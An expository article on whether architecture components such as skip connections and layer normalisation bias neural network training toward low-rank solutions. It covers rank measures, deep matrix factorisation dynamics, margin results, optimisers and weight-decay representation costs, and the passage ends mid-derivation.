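# Implicit regularisation from architecture: skip connections, layer normalisation and low-rank solutions

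## Implicit regularisation, rank and the transformer block

Implicit regularisation, also called implicit bias, is the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the training objective rewards the difference. It matters most for large neural networks, which usually have more adjustable parameters, or weights, than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the same data. A network's architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations whose weights are learned in training, can influence which of these settings training finds. Every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network. Some researchers hold that these components bias training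 toward low-rank solutions, which are roughly those that use few independent directions.

Interest in such preferences grew out of a puzzle about generalisation, a trained model's ability to do well on examples outside its training set. Classical statistics predicts that a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the noise and then fail on new data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, enlarging the single hidden layer step by step. Thirty-two hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as they added more, even with no penalty in the objective. They argued that most of the perfect fits available to a large network would generalise terribly, so the optimiser must be favouring solutions that were simple in some sense they could not yet name.

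Two years later, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported experiments on an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the usual penalties and tricks, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Adding weight decay, the most common penalty, raised test accuracy only to 86.03%. When the training images were given random labels, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. The network can therefore memorise its training data, yet with real labels it learns a solution that generalises.

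### Explicit penalties and implicit preferences

Training minimises a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network with weights θ fits the data. Gradient descent does this in small steps, each one against the slope of the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

An explicit penalty adds a second term to the loss. Weight decay adds λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of squared weights. Before the usual gradient update at each step, this multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size.

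An implicit preference for some solutions over others can arise without a penalty term in the loss. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally, because the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 1), so it ends at (1, 1). The sum of squares there is 2, the smallest of any perfect fit, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). Zhang and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general. The preference depends on the starting point, though. From (3, 0), gradient descent ends at (2.5, −0.5).

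In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat trained weights as if they minimised L(θ) + R(θ), where L is the training loss and R is the implicit penalty they want to measure. At such a minimum the gradients of L and R cancel, so the gradient of R is the gradient of L with its sign reversed. The method recovers the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping of gradient descent. They also note that exact derivations of implicit regularisation mostly cover matrix factorisation, linear or shallow networks, and full-batch gradient descent, which differ from the models and training methods used in practice.

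### Rank and its measures

Every matrix acts on a vector by rotating it, stretching it along perpendicular axes, and rotating it again. The stretching factors are the singular values, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and the rank is how many of them are nonzero. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 turns every input into a combination of the same three directions.

Exact rank is nearly useless for measured data, because a little noise makes every singular value non-zero. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) examined 679 real networks, including brain wiring diagrams, food webs and social networks. The rank of the connection matrix was often comparable to its size, but the singular values decreased quickly. Researchers therefore use continuous measures that estimate how many singular values are large enough to matter.

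The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. Roy and Vetterli defined the effective rank in *The Effective Rank*, a 2007 signal-processing paper. They divide each singular value by the total to get shares pᵢ that sum to 1. The effective rank is then e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. It lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank exactly when all non-zero singular values are equal.

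The singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 of an example matrix sum to 8, so their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of these shares is 1.21, which gives an effective rank of e^1.21 ≈ 3.36. The squared singular values are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 22, so the stable rank is 22/16 ≈ 1.38. The table adds the other quantities used in the literature, with a second matrix for comparison.

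| Measure | Formula | Singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | Singular values 3, 3, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of σᵢ above 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | Σσᵢ | 8 | 6 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.38 | 2 |
| Effective rank | exp H(p), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 3.36 | 2 |
| Same, no exponential | H(p) | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank from squares | exp H(q), with qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² | 2.28 | 2 |
| Same, no exponential | H(q) | 0.82 | 0.69 |
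| Participation ratio of squares | 1 / Σqᵢ² | 1.77 | 2 |

The first matrix has the lower stable rank and participation ratio, because one direction dominates it, while the second has the lower rank and effective rank. Either can reasonably be called the lower-rank matrix, so a claim that training "lowers the rank" can be true by one measure and false by another.

The nuclear norm is also the only entry in its column that depends on the scale of the matrix. Multiplying a matrix by ten makes its nuclear norm ten times larger and leaves the other entries unchanged, so a falling nuclear norm may mean only that the weights are shrinking.

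The minimum-norm cost of a function links weight decay to rank. Weight decay penalises the weights, and the architecture determines how that penalty applies to the function the network computes. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, defines this cost as the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can represent the function. If a network stores a matrix directly, the cost is the sum of squared singular values: 25 for a matrix with singular values 5 and 0, and 20 for one with 4 and 2, so the rank-two matrix has the lower cost. If the network instead stores the matrix as a product of two matrices, the cost is twice the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), as Neyshabur and colleagues recall. The costs are then 10 and 12, so the rank-one matrix has the lower cost. The objective has the same explicit penalty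 on the weights in both cases and no term for rank, so the preference for low rank comes from the factorisation.

### One name for several quantities

Most of the lower rows of the table use the label "effective rank", but the papers define it differently. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, uses Roy and Vetterli's formula and divides by the width of the network, so that 1 means a perfectly even spectrum. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, cite the same source but drop the exponential. They also apply the formula to a Gram matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs, whose singular values are the squares of those of the features. Features with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 would score 0.82 under their definition, whereas Roy and Vetterli's measure is never below 1. For trained networks of different depths, Huh and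 colleagues plot values between about 1.4 and 2.2, which correspond to roughly four and nine dimensions once the exponential is restored.

Conventions can even change within a single work. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies the exponential formula to the singular values of weights and gradients, but for features it uses the covariance matrix, so the singular values enter squared. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, and *ER-LoRA* (2025) uses it for both the entropy measure and the stable rank.

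Dropping the exponential does not change which of two matrices scores higher, but squaring the singular values can. Singular values of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 2.93 by the original formula and 1.58 when squared, while 3, 3, 0 and 0 have an effective rank of 2 either way. Numbers from two papers are comparable only when the exponential, the squaring and any division by width all match. No convention is the correct one, and *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), which uses a participation ratio, concedes that there is "no a priori reason for such a choice".

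### The transformer block

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector h of d numbers. The network updates these vectors in a long series of blocks. Following Everett, the feedforward block is

h_new = h + W_down σ(W_up Norm(h))

and it is easiest to read from the inside out.

Norm stands for normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries of h from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the output does not depend on the length of h. A learned gain and shift usually follow. The variant RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and only divides by the root mean square.

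The matrix W_up expands the vector, typically to four times its width. The activation σ then acts on each number separately; the classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. W_down brings the result back to d numbers. Together, these operations form the residual branch, and the "h +" in front is the skip connection. If the weights in the branch are zero, the block outputs h unchanged.

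Feedforward blocks process each token separately. They alternate with attention blocks, which move information between tokens. In an attention block, each token's vector receives a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from other tokens, with larger weights for pairs that match better. Attention blocks have their own skip connections and normalisation.

The Pre-Norm arrangement above normalises the input of the branch, so a block computes h + f(Norm(h)). Post-Norm normalises after the addition, so a block computes Norm(h + f(h)). The original transformer of 2017 used Post-Norm, and most current models use Pre-Norm. The choice affects the balance between the branch and the skip connection. Under Pre-Norm, the skip connections carry h from the first block to the last without normalising it, and h grows longer as the branches add to it. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*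 (2025) notes that later blocks then produce larger outputs too. Post-Norm resets the length after every addition, which rescales both the skip connection's copy of h and the branch's output.

### Which object has low rank?

A transformer contains many matrices, and researchers who report low rank often mean different ones. Some mean a single weight matrix W, such as W_up. Others mean its change during training, W − W₀, where W₀ is the random initial matrix. These can have very different ranks. If training adds a rank-one change to a random 256 × 256 matrix of rank 256, the sum still has rank at least 255. *ER-LoRA* compares the spectrum of a pretrained vision model's original weights with that of the change that further training makes to them.

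Other measurements concern the vectors that the weights produce. One can stack the token vectors of a single input into a matrix with one row per token. Low rank in this matrix means that the tokens have become alike, and the extreme case is called rank collapse. One can also stack one feature vector from each of many inputs, as *RankMe* (2022) does to predict how useful a model's features will be for later tasks. If every sentence gave identical vectors for all its tokens, but different sentences gave very different vectors, the first matrix would have rank one for each sentence and the second could have full rank. Feature rank also depends on the data, because a full-rank weight matrix still produces rank-one features when all its inputs lie on a line through the origin.

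A further object is the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the first vector h₀ alters the last one. For a network of L residual blocks it is a product,

(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

where I is the identity matrix, the contribution of the skip connection, and each J is the Jacobian of one branch.

Rank can also be defined for the whole function the network computes. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, gives two definitions for nonlinear functions. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that the Jacobian reaches at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two continuous piecewise linear steps with only k numbers passing between them. Jacot proves that the bottleneck rank is at least the Jacobian rank and can be larger. For example, a map that squashes a square ring onto its inner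 edge has a Jacobian of rank one everywhere, because its output is a curve. Its bottleneck rank is two, because no continuous function can map a closed loop into a line without sending two of its points to the same place.

A bias towards low-rank weights need not be a bias towards low-rank functions, especially when there are skip connections. In a linear block h + Wh, setting W = 0 gives a weight matrix of rank zero, but the block computes the identity, which has full rank. Setting W = −I gives a full-rank weight matrix, but the block always outputs zero. Boix-Adsera raises this as the obvious objection to any low-rank theory of networks with skip connections, because small weights in the branches make the full-rank identity the easiest function to represent.

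### The claim and its two cruxes

The claim that skip connections and layer normalisation bias gradient descent toward low-rank solutions is neither definitely true nor false until we specify which object has low rank and how its rank is measured, and two disputes remain even then.

One question is where the preference for low rank comes from. It could come from gradient descent, as the smallest-norm solution did in the two-weight example. It could also come from weight decay, through the minimum-norm cost. Boix-Adsera cautions that this cost only approximates the real bias, since training may never find the minimum-norm weights, and that the preference may be different without weight decay. Or it could come from the architecture alone. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank features in deeper networks, so almost any search method would tend to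 find them. If the preference comes from weight decay, switching weight decay off should remove it, whereas one that comes from the architecture should remain even when random search replaces gradient descent.

The other dispute is whether the preference is for low rank or for something that often accompanies it, such as small norm. A matrix with singular values 5 and 0 has rank one and nuclear norm 5, while one with singular values 2 and 2 has rank two and nuclear norm 4. If both fit the data, a preference for small nuclear norm picks the one with the higher rank. Neyshabur and colleagues thought norm was the better candidate because, in many matrix factorisation problems, a limit on norm suits the data better than a limit on rank.

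Neither property comes with a guarantee of good generalisation. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe that classical theory ties good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one model that training selects. They know of no theorem connecting the second kind of simplicity to generalisation, and they object that the word "simple" has been used as if there were one.

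## How gradient descent on products of matrices favours low rank

Gradient descent can favour low rank without weight decay, skip connections or normalisation. The best-understood example is a model that learns a matrix as a product of other matrices. Most of the theory concerns matrix completion, the task of filling in a partly observed table, such as viewers' ratings of films. The observed entries are the training examples and the hidden entries the test examples. When the true table has low rank, a method that favours low-rank solutions predicts the hidden entries well.

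If training adjusts the entries of the matrix W directly, the loss depends only on the observed entries, so gradient descent never changes the hidden ones. Starting from zero, it leaves them all at zero. Now write W as a product of N matrices,

W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁

and run gradient descent on the factors. Each factor is large enough for the product to have any rank, so the model can represent exactly the same matrices as before. But changing one entry of a factor changes many entries of the product at once, including hidden ones. The number of factors, N, is the depth, because the product is also a neural network with N layers and no activation functions (a deep linear network).

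### The singular-value equation

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora et al., 2019) derives how fast each singular value of W grows under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The derivation assumes that neighbouring factors start out balanced, meaning W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ. Random weights close to zero satisfy this approximately. In a product of N balanced factors, all the factors have the same non-zero singular values, so a singular value σ of the product is the N-th power of a singular value s of each factor.

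In the simplest case, every factor is the same number s and the product is w = s^N. If the loss falls at rate g as w increases, then by the chain rule the gradient moves each factor at a rate of g times the product of the other N − 1 factors, so s grows at the rate g s^(N−1). Since w changes N s^(N−1) times as fast as s, it grows at the rate N g s^(2N−2), which is N g w^(2−2/N) after substituting s = w^(1/N). The other factors therefore scale both the gradient for each factor and the effect of that factor's change on the product.

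For matrices, the same holds for each singular value separately:

dσ_r/dt = N σ_r^(2−2/N) g_r, where g_r = −u_rᵀ ∇ℓ(W) v_r

Here u_r and v_r are the singular vectors for σ_r, ℓ is the loss, and g_r is the rate at which the loss falls as σ_r increases. The table gives the growth rates of singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 when g = 1 for both.

| Depth N | Exponent 2 − 2/N | Growth rate of σ = 0.1 | Growth rate of σ = 0.01 | Ratio |
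|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 0.139 | 0.0065 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 0.126 | 0.004 | 31.6 |

With no factorisation, the two singular values grow equally fast. With more factors, the larger one grows faster, and its advantage increases as it grows. As the number of factors N increases further, the ratio of their growth rates approaches 100.

Arora and colleagues also analyse the case where the data consist of a single measurement, a weighted sum of the entries of W. Suppose two singular values both start at 0.001 and the signal for the second is half as strong as for the first. By their formula, when the first reaches 1, the second is 0.5 at depth 1, 0.032 at depth 2 and 0.006 at depth 3. At depth 3 the second never exceeds 0.008, however large the first becomes.

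Their experiments agreed with the equation. They trained products of different depths on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a random 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. In both cases greater depth led to a few large singular values and many small ones. When they trained on only a few entries of a low-rank matrix, products of depth 3 and 4 recovered the rest much more accurately than products of depth 2.

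Gradient descent can still reach a high-rank solution. If the data cannot be fitted without a weak direction, the gradient keeps acting on that direction and it eventually grows. The bias matters when a few directions are enough to fit the training data, because the loss then reaches zero and the gradient vanishes before the other directions have grown.

### Nuclear norm or rank?

The equation describes the path of training but does not give a quantity that the final solution minimises. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, had already proposed one, the nuclear norm, for symmetric matrices of the form X = UUᵀ. In one experiment they tried to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, far fewer than its 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent on X fitted the measurements but recovered the matrix badly. Gradient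 descent on U, starting close to zero and taking small steps, recovered it well, and the result had almost the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fitted the measurements.

"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectured that, as the starting matrix shrinks to zero, gradient flow on U converges to the matrix UUᵀ that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, provided that a limit exists and fits the data. The conjecture was attractive because the sum of squared entries of U equals the nuclear norm of UUᵀ. If it were true, gradient descent with no penalty would pick the same solution as gradient descent with very small weight decay.

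Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order in which one multiplies them does not matter. The case of a single measurement matrix A gives the idea. At time t the solution is

X_t = e^(sA) X₀ e^(sA)

where s is a number that changes during training. If X₀ is tiny, s has to become very large before X_t can fit the data, and by then the directions in which A has its largest eigenvalue have outgrown all the others. The result has a small nuclear norm, but it also tends to have low rank, so examples like this one cannot tell the two explanations apart.

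Arora and colleagues tested whether gradient descent favours low nuclear norm or low rank by varying the number of observed entries. With many entries, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, and gradient descent converged to it at every depth they tested. With fewer entries the two fits differ, and gradient descent reached a solution with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than the fit that minimises nuclear norm. The gap was wider at depth 3 than at depth 2. They also showed that the proof for commuting measurements holds at any depth, so it could not explain why depth made a difference in their experiments.

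Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then constructed an example in which the two goals conflict completely. The task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both 1, whose lower-right entry is 0 and whose upper-left entry x is hidden. Every exact fit has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. With x = 0 they are 1 and 1, which gives a nuclear norm of 2 and an effective rank of 2. With x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, which gives a nuclear norm of 10.2 and an effective rank of 1.06. The effective rank falls only as x moves away from zero, which increases the nuclear norm.

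Gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices can take the upper-left entry x to infinity. Singular values of the product slow down as they approach zero and never cross it, so the determinant keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, training can approach an exact fit, where the determinant is −1, but never reach it. Near a fit, the off-diagonal entries are about 1 and the lower-right entry is a small number d. A positive determinant requires x·d to exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, so x must be larger than about 1/d. As the loss falls to zero, so does d, and x grows without bound. Razin and Cohen proved that every norm then grows at least in proportion to 1/√loss, while the effective rank falls to 1. For the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time.

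This does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which only covers cases where a finite limit exists. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) does refute it, with a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix whose observed entries are all 1 or 100. One completion has rank two and the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Another has rank one and nuclear norm 20,002. The paper proves that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start converges to the rank-one matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues had thought norm a better candidate than rank for what training implicitly minimises, but these examples support rank for products trained without a penalty.

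### Learning in stages

Li and colleagues also proposed that gradient flow performs what they call greedy low-rank learning, rather than minimising a norm. This procedure starts from the zero matrix and looks for the best fit of rank one. If that does not fit the data, it adds a tiny amount of the new direction that reduces the loss fastest and looks for a good fit of rank two. It continues like this until the loss cannot go any lower.

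Each stage ends near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss is not at a minimum. A simple example is a model that multiplies two numbers a and b and should output 1. The gradient is zero at a = b = 0, because the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a. The loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. For products of matrices, the zero matrix is a saddle point, and the best fits of rank one, two and so on can be others.

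When every entry is observed, Li and colleagues give an exact solution. If the true matrix has eigenvalues μ_i and training starts from α times the identity matrix, each singular value follows

dσ_i/dt = 2σ_i(μ_i − σ_i)

which is the singular-value equation at depth 2 with the signal μ_i − σ_i. Each σ_i stays close to zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2μ_i) and then rises quickly to μ_i. With eigenvalues 4 and 1 and a start of one millionth, the first rises at about time 1.7 and the second at about 6.9. At time 3 the singular values are 4.00 and 0.0004, so the matrix is almost exactly rank one. In this example training eventually learns the whole matrix. When some entries are hidden, it can stop at an early stage, as soon as a low-rank matrix fits everything observed.

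The proof is strongest for the first stage. Li and colleagues showed that gradient flow, in the limit of small initialisation, follows the greedy procedure up to rank one, and stays there if the rank-one matrix it finds fits the data. The only substantial condition is that one direction reduces the loss faster than any other. The later stages require further conditions on how training approaches each saddle. The greedy procedure can also miss the lowest-rank fit.

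*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a single account of learning in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, including those with activation functions. In this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few hidden units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. Linear networks, which learn solutions of increasing rank, are a special case. In other architectures, simplicity therefore means using few units, which limits the rank of some weight matrices but is not the same as having low rank.

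Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed how a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle, at zero weights. They proved that in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4), which grows slowly, from 2 at layer 16 to 3 at layer 81. The first few layers can have higher rank, and the paper includes a small dataset for which the first matrix has rank two. Bantzis and colleagues therefore think that the right measure for these networks is the bottleneck rank, the smallest dimension through which the function can be factored. They conjecture that it rises one saddle at a time, but their proof covers only the escape from the first saddle.

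The time spent at a saddle also matters because training stops after a limited number of steps, and the final model lacks anything the network has not learned by then. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates this time for networks with smooth activations and a single output, where the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at a normal scale. The time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^−(r−2) for r ≥ 3. With ε = 0.01 and constants left out, the times for r = 2, 3 and 4 are 4.6, 100 and 10,000. The total number of layers affects only the constants.

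Rawal and DeWeese also found that when the target combines several features, a network with one output learns them all together during its first escape, so learning one feature at a time is not guaranteed. They cite earlier experiments in which the loss fell in steps, including some on residual networks and vision transformers.

### Large starting weights

The stages appear only when the singular values start small. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, if the singular values start at 0.5 instead of one millionth, they reach about 2.8 and 0.67 by time 0.35. Both are then a large fraction of their final values, and the matrix is never close to rank one.

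With large starting weights, a wide network can enter the lazy regime, where each weight moves so little relative to its size that the output is almost a linear function of the changes in the weights. Gradient descent then finds a fit close to where it started, as in the two-weight example that began at (3, 0), and does not remove the many directions of the random starting matrices. Bantzis and colleagues point out that a network in this regime cannot learn some functions that it can learn from smaller starting weights.

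The need for a small initialisation is less strict in deeper products. Arora and colleagues initialised their weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, then tried a half and a quarter of that. Smaller initial weights strengthened the tendency toward low rank at depth 2 but made no visible difference at depths 3 and 4. Li and colleagues explain this with a theorem about early training: with three or more factors, the path of gradient flow depends much less on the exact size of the initial weights.

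In a linear network with skip connections, each factor of the product is I + W_j. If the branch weights are close to zero, the product is close to the identity rather than to zero, and all its singular values are close to 1. The singular-value equation still applies, but σ^(2−2/N) is then about 1 for every direction, so this factor initially favours no direction over another. The bias towards low rank can still arise inside a branch. If W_up and W_down in a transformer's feedforward branch both start near zero, they form a two-factor product close to its own saddle. The bias would then favour low-rank branches, while the identity path keeps the rank of the whole block high.

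### Classification and the maximum margin

So far the loss could reach zero at finite weights, but in classification it usually cannot. Suppose each label y is 1 or −1 and each example x adds e^(−y f(x)) to the loss, where f(x) is the network's output. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights always reduces the loss, so the weights grow forever. Training can still favour some solutions over others through the direction in which the weights grow.

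Suppose a linear classifier gives two examples the values y f(x) = 1 and 2 when its weights have length 1. At length 10 the values are 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss as the second. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the example nearest the decision boundary, so training turns the weights to move that example further from the boundary. Its distance from the boundary, which is y f(x) divided by the length of the weights, is the margin.

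A network is homogeneous of degree M if multiplying all its weights by a positive number a multiplies its output by a^M. A ReLU network with M layers and no bias terms is one example. As Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, recount, earlier work established that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges in direction to the solution with the largest margin. For homogeneous networks the margin rises almost steadily, and the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

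minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

These conditions do not guarantee even a locally optimal solution. But ‖θ‖² is the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises, so in the long run a classifier trained without weight decay moves towards the kind of solution that weight decay would pick. The minimum-norm cost of an architecture is therefore relevant even when the training objective has no penalty. This result also does not require a small initialisation, because the weight norm eventually becomes much larger than its initial value.

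For deep linear classifiers, Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2019 that each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix. In *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, Le and Jegelka (2022) extended part of this result to nonlinear networks whose last few layers are linear, including linear layers with skip connections. If the weights in those layers grow without bound and the signs of all the weights stop changing, the largest singular value accounts for at least a minimum share of each matrix's norm, and that minimum depends only on the architecture. The linear result relies on alignment between neighbouring layers, which Le and Jegelka showed can fail for a full weight matrix in a ReLU network. In earlier experiments on the image classifier AlexNet, one fully connected layer had stopped short of rank one.

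A network with skip connections is not homogeneous. Two linear layers with skip connections compute

(I + W₂)(I + W₁)x = x + (W₁ + W₂)x + W₂W₁x

and multiplying both weight matrices by 10 multiplies the three terms by 1, 10 and 100. Cai and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that the departures from homogeneity grow more slowly than the main term. They prove that the margin still rises almost steadily, that the weights still converge in direction, and that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions of a margin problem. The theorem explicitly includes skip connections. It applies to classification with two classes, and only after the loss has fallen below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

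The margin problem in the theorem uses a simplified network that keeps only the terms that dominate when the weights are very large. In the example above, that leaves W₂W₁x, and the skip connections disappear. So the theorem describes networks with skip connections only after the branches have outgrown the skip paths, which may take a very long time. In the analysis, the length of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/M). With M = 3, doubling their length at time 1,000 would take until about time 10^24. Any effect of skip connections on the rank of a network with finite training has to come from an earlier phase.

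### Adam and Muon

Most large models are trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon takes the update that gradient descent with momentum would make to a whole weight matrix and sets all the update's non-zero singular values to 1. Language models trained with Muon include DeepSeek-V4.

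Muon removes the difference in growth rates that makes gradient descent learn in stages. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent on a product of two matrices with a simplified Muon that has no momentum. Under gradient descent, a component of strength s emerges after a time proportional to 1/s. Under simplified Muon, all components grow at the same speed, and a component of strength s is complete after a time proportional to √s. For components of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one first, in about a quarter of the time the weaker one takes. Simplified Muon completes the weaker one first, in half the time the stronger one takes, and the product never passes through a rank-one stage.

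They then trained a linear network to translate between seven input and seven output formats through one shared 64 × 64 matrix, using 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The task needs a rank-4 matrix. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, found a matrix of approximately that rank. Simplified Muon's training loss also converged to zero, but its matrix had a much higher effective rank and failed on the pairs left out of training. A similar difference appears in their theory of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, where gradient descent learns the heads one at a time and simplified Muon learns them all together.

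The optimiser also changes which margin training maximises. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Muon favours solutions in which the largest singular value of any weight matrix is small, and that Adam favours solutions in which the largest absolute value of any weight is small. The proofs assume that the learning rate shrinks quickly and that the weights converge in direction. Neither the largest singular value nor the largest weight measures rank. A matrix with singular values 5, 5 and 5 has the same largest singular value as one with 5, 0 and 0, although its sum of squared weights is three times as large. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has the same largest absolute weight as the one with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the first has rank one and the second has rank two.

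For Adam, even this result depends on the learning rate. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies the common case where the learning rate stays constant or shrinks slowly. It proves that, for deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant rate, no squared norm of the weights describes the solutions that Adam favours. The running averages in Adam settle into fixed proportions that depend on the course of training. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed step size for each weight, and it maximises a margin defined by a norm that scales each weight differently. Two runs on the same data can therefore end in different directions if they start from different weights.

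## How skip connections change the rank that weight decay prefers

In products of matrices, gradient descent reaches low rank because of the path it takes from small starting weights. Weight decay can also lead to low rank. It penalises each function according to the size of the weights needed to compute it, and in some architectures low-rank functions need the smallest weights. Skip connections change how large those weights must be, because they let a network carry its input forward without using any weights.

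### The price of a function

The minimum-norm cost R(f) of a function f is the smallest sum of squared weights with which the architecture can compute it. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) point out in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* that training with weight decay of strength μ amounts to minimising L(f) + μR(f) over functions, where L is the training loss. For any given function, the penalty is lowest when the network computes it with the smallest sum of squared weights, so R fully determines which functions weight decay prefers.

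Architecture affects R even when it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Linear networks with a single output all compute weighted sums of their inputs. Dai and colleagues show that in a fully connected network, R depends only on the length of the vector of coefficients in that sum. In a deep diagonal network, whose hidden layers multiply each input by its own weight, R is low for sums that use few inputs. In a deep linear convolutional network, R is low for coefficient vectors made up of few frequencies.

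### What it costs to copy

A linear network of depth L without skip connections computes A = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁. To produce a singular value σ it needs L numbers that multiply to σ, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all of them equal σ^(1/L). Together they then cost Lσ^(2/L). Dai and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the weights is cheaper, provided that the hidden layers are wide enough, so

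R(A) = L Σ σᵢ^(2/L)

At depth 2 this is twice the nuclear norm. At greater depths it is a power of what *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) calls the Schatten-(2/L) quasi-norm, which is like the nuclear norm but raises each singular value to the power 2/L before summing. The table gives R(A)/L, the representation cost per layer, for two matrices.

| Depth L | Singular values 1, 1 | Singular values 4, 0 |
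|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.06 |

The rank-one matrix has the larger weight-decay penalty of the two up to depth 3 and the smaller one from depth 5 onwards. As the depth L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero σ, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank.

Jacot, in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expands the formula for large L. The first two terms are

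R(A) ≈ L · rank(A) + 2 ln(product of the non-zero singular values)

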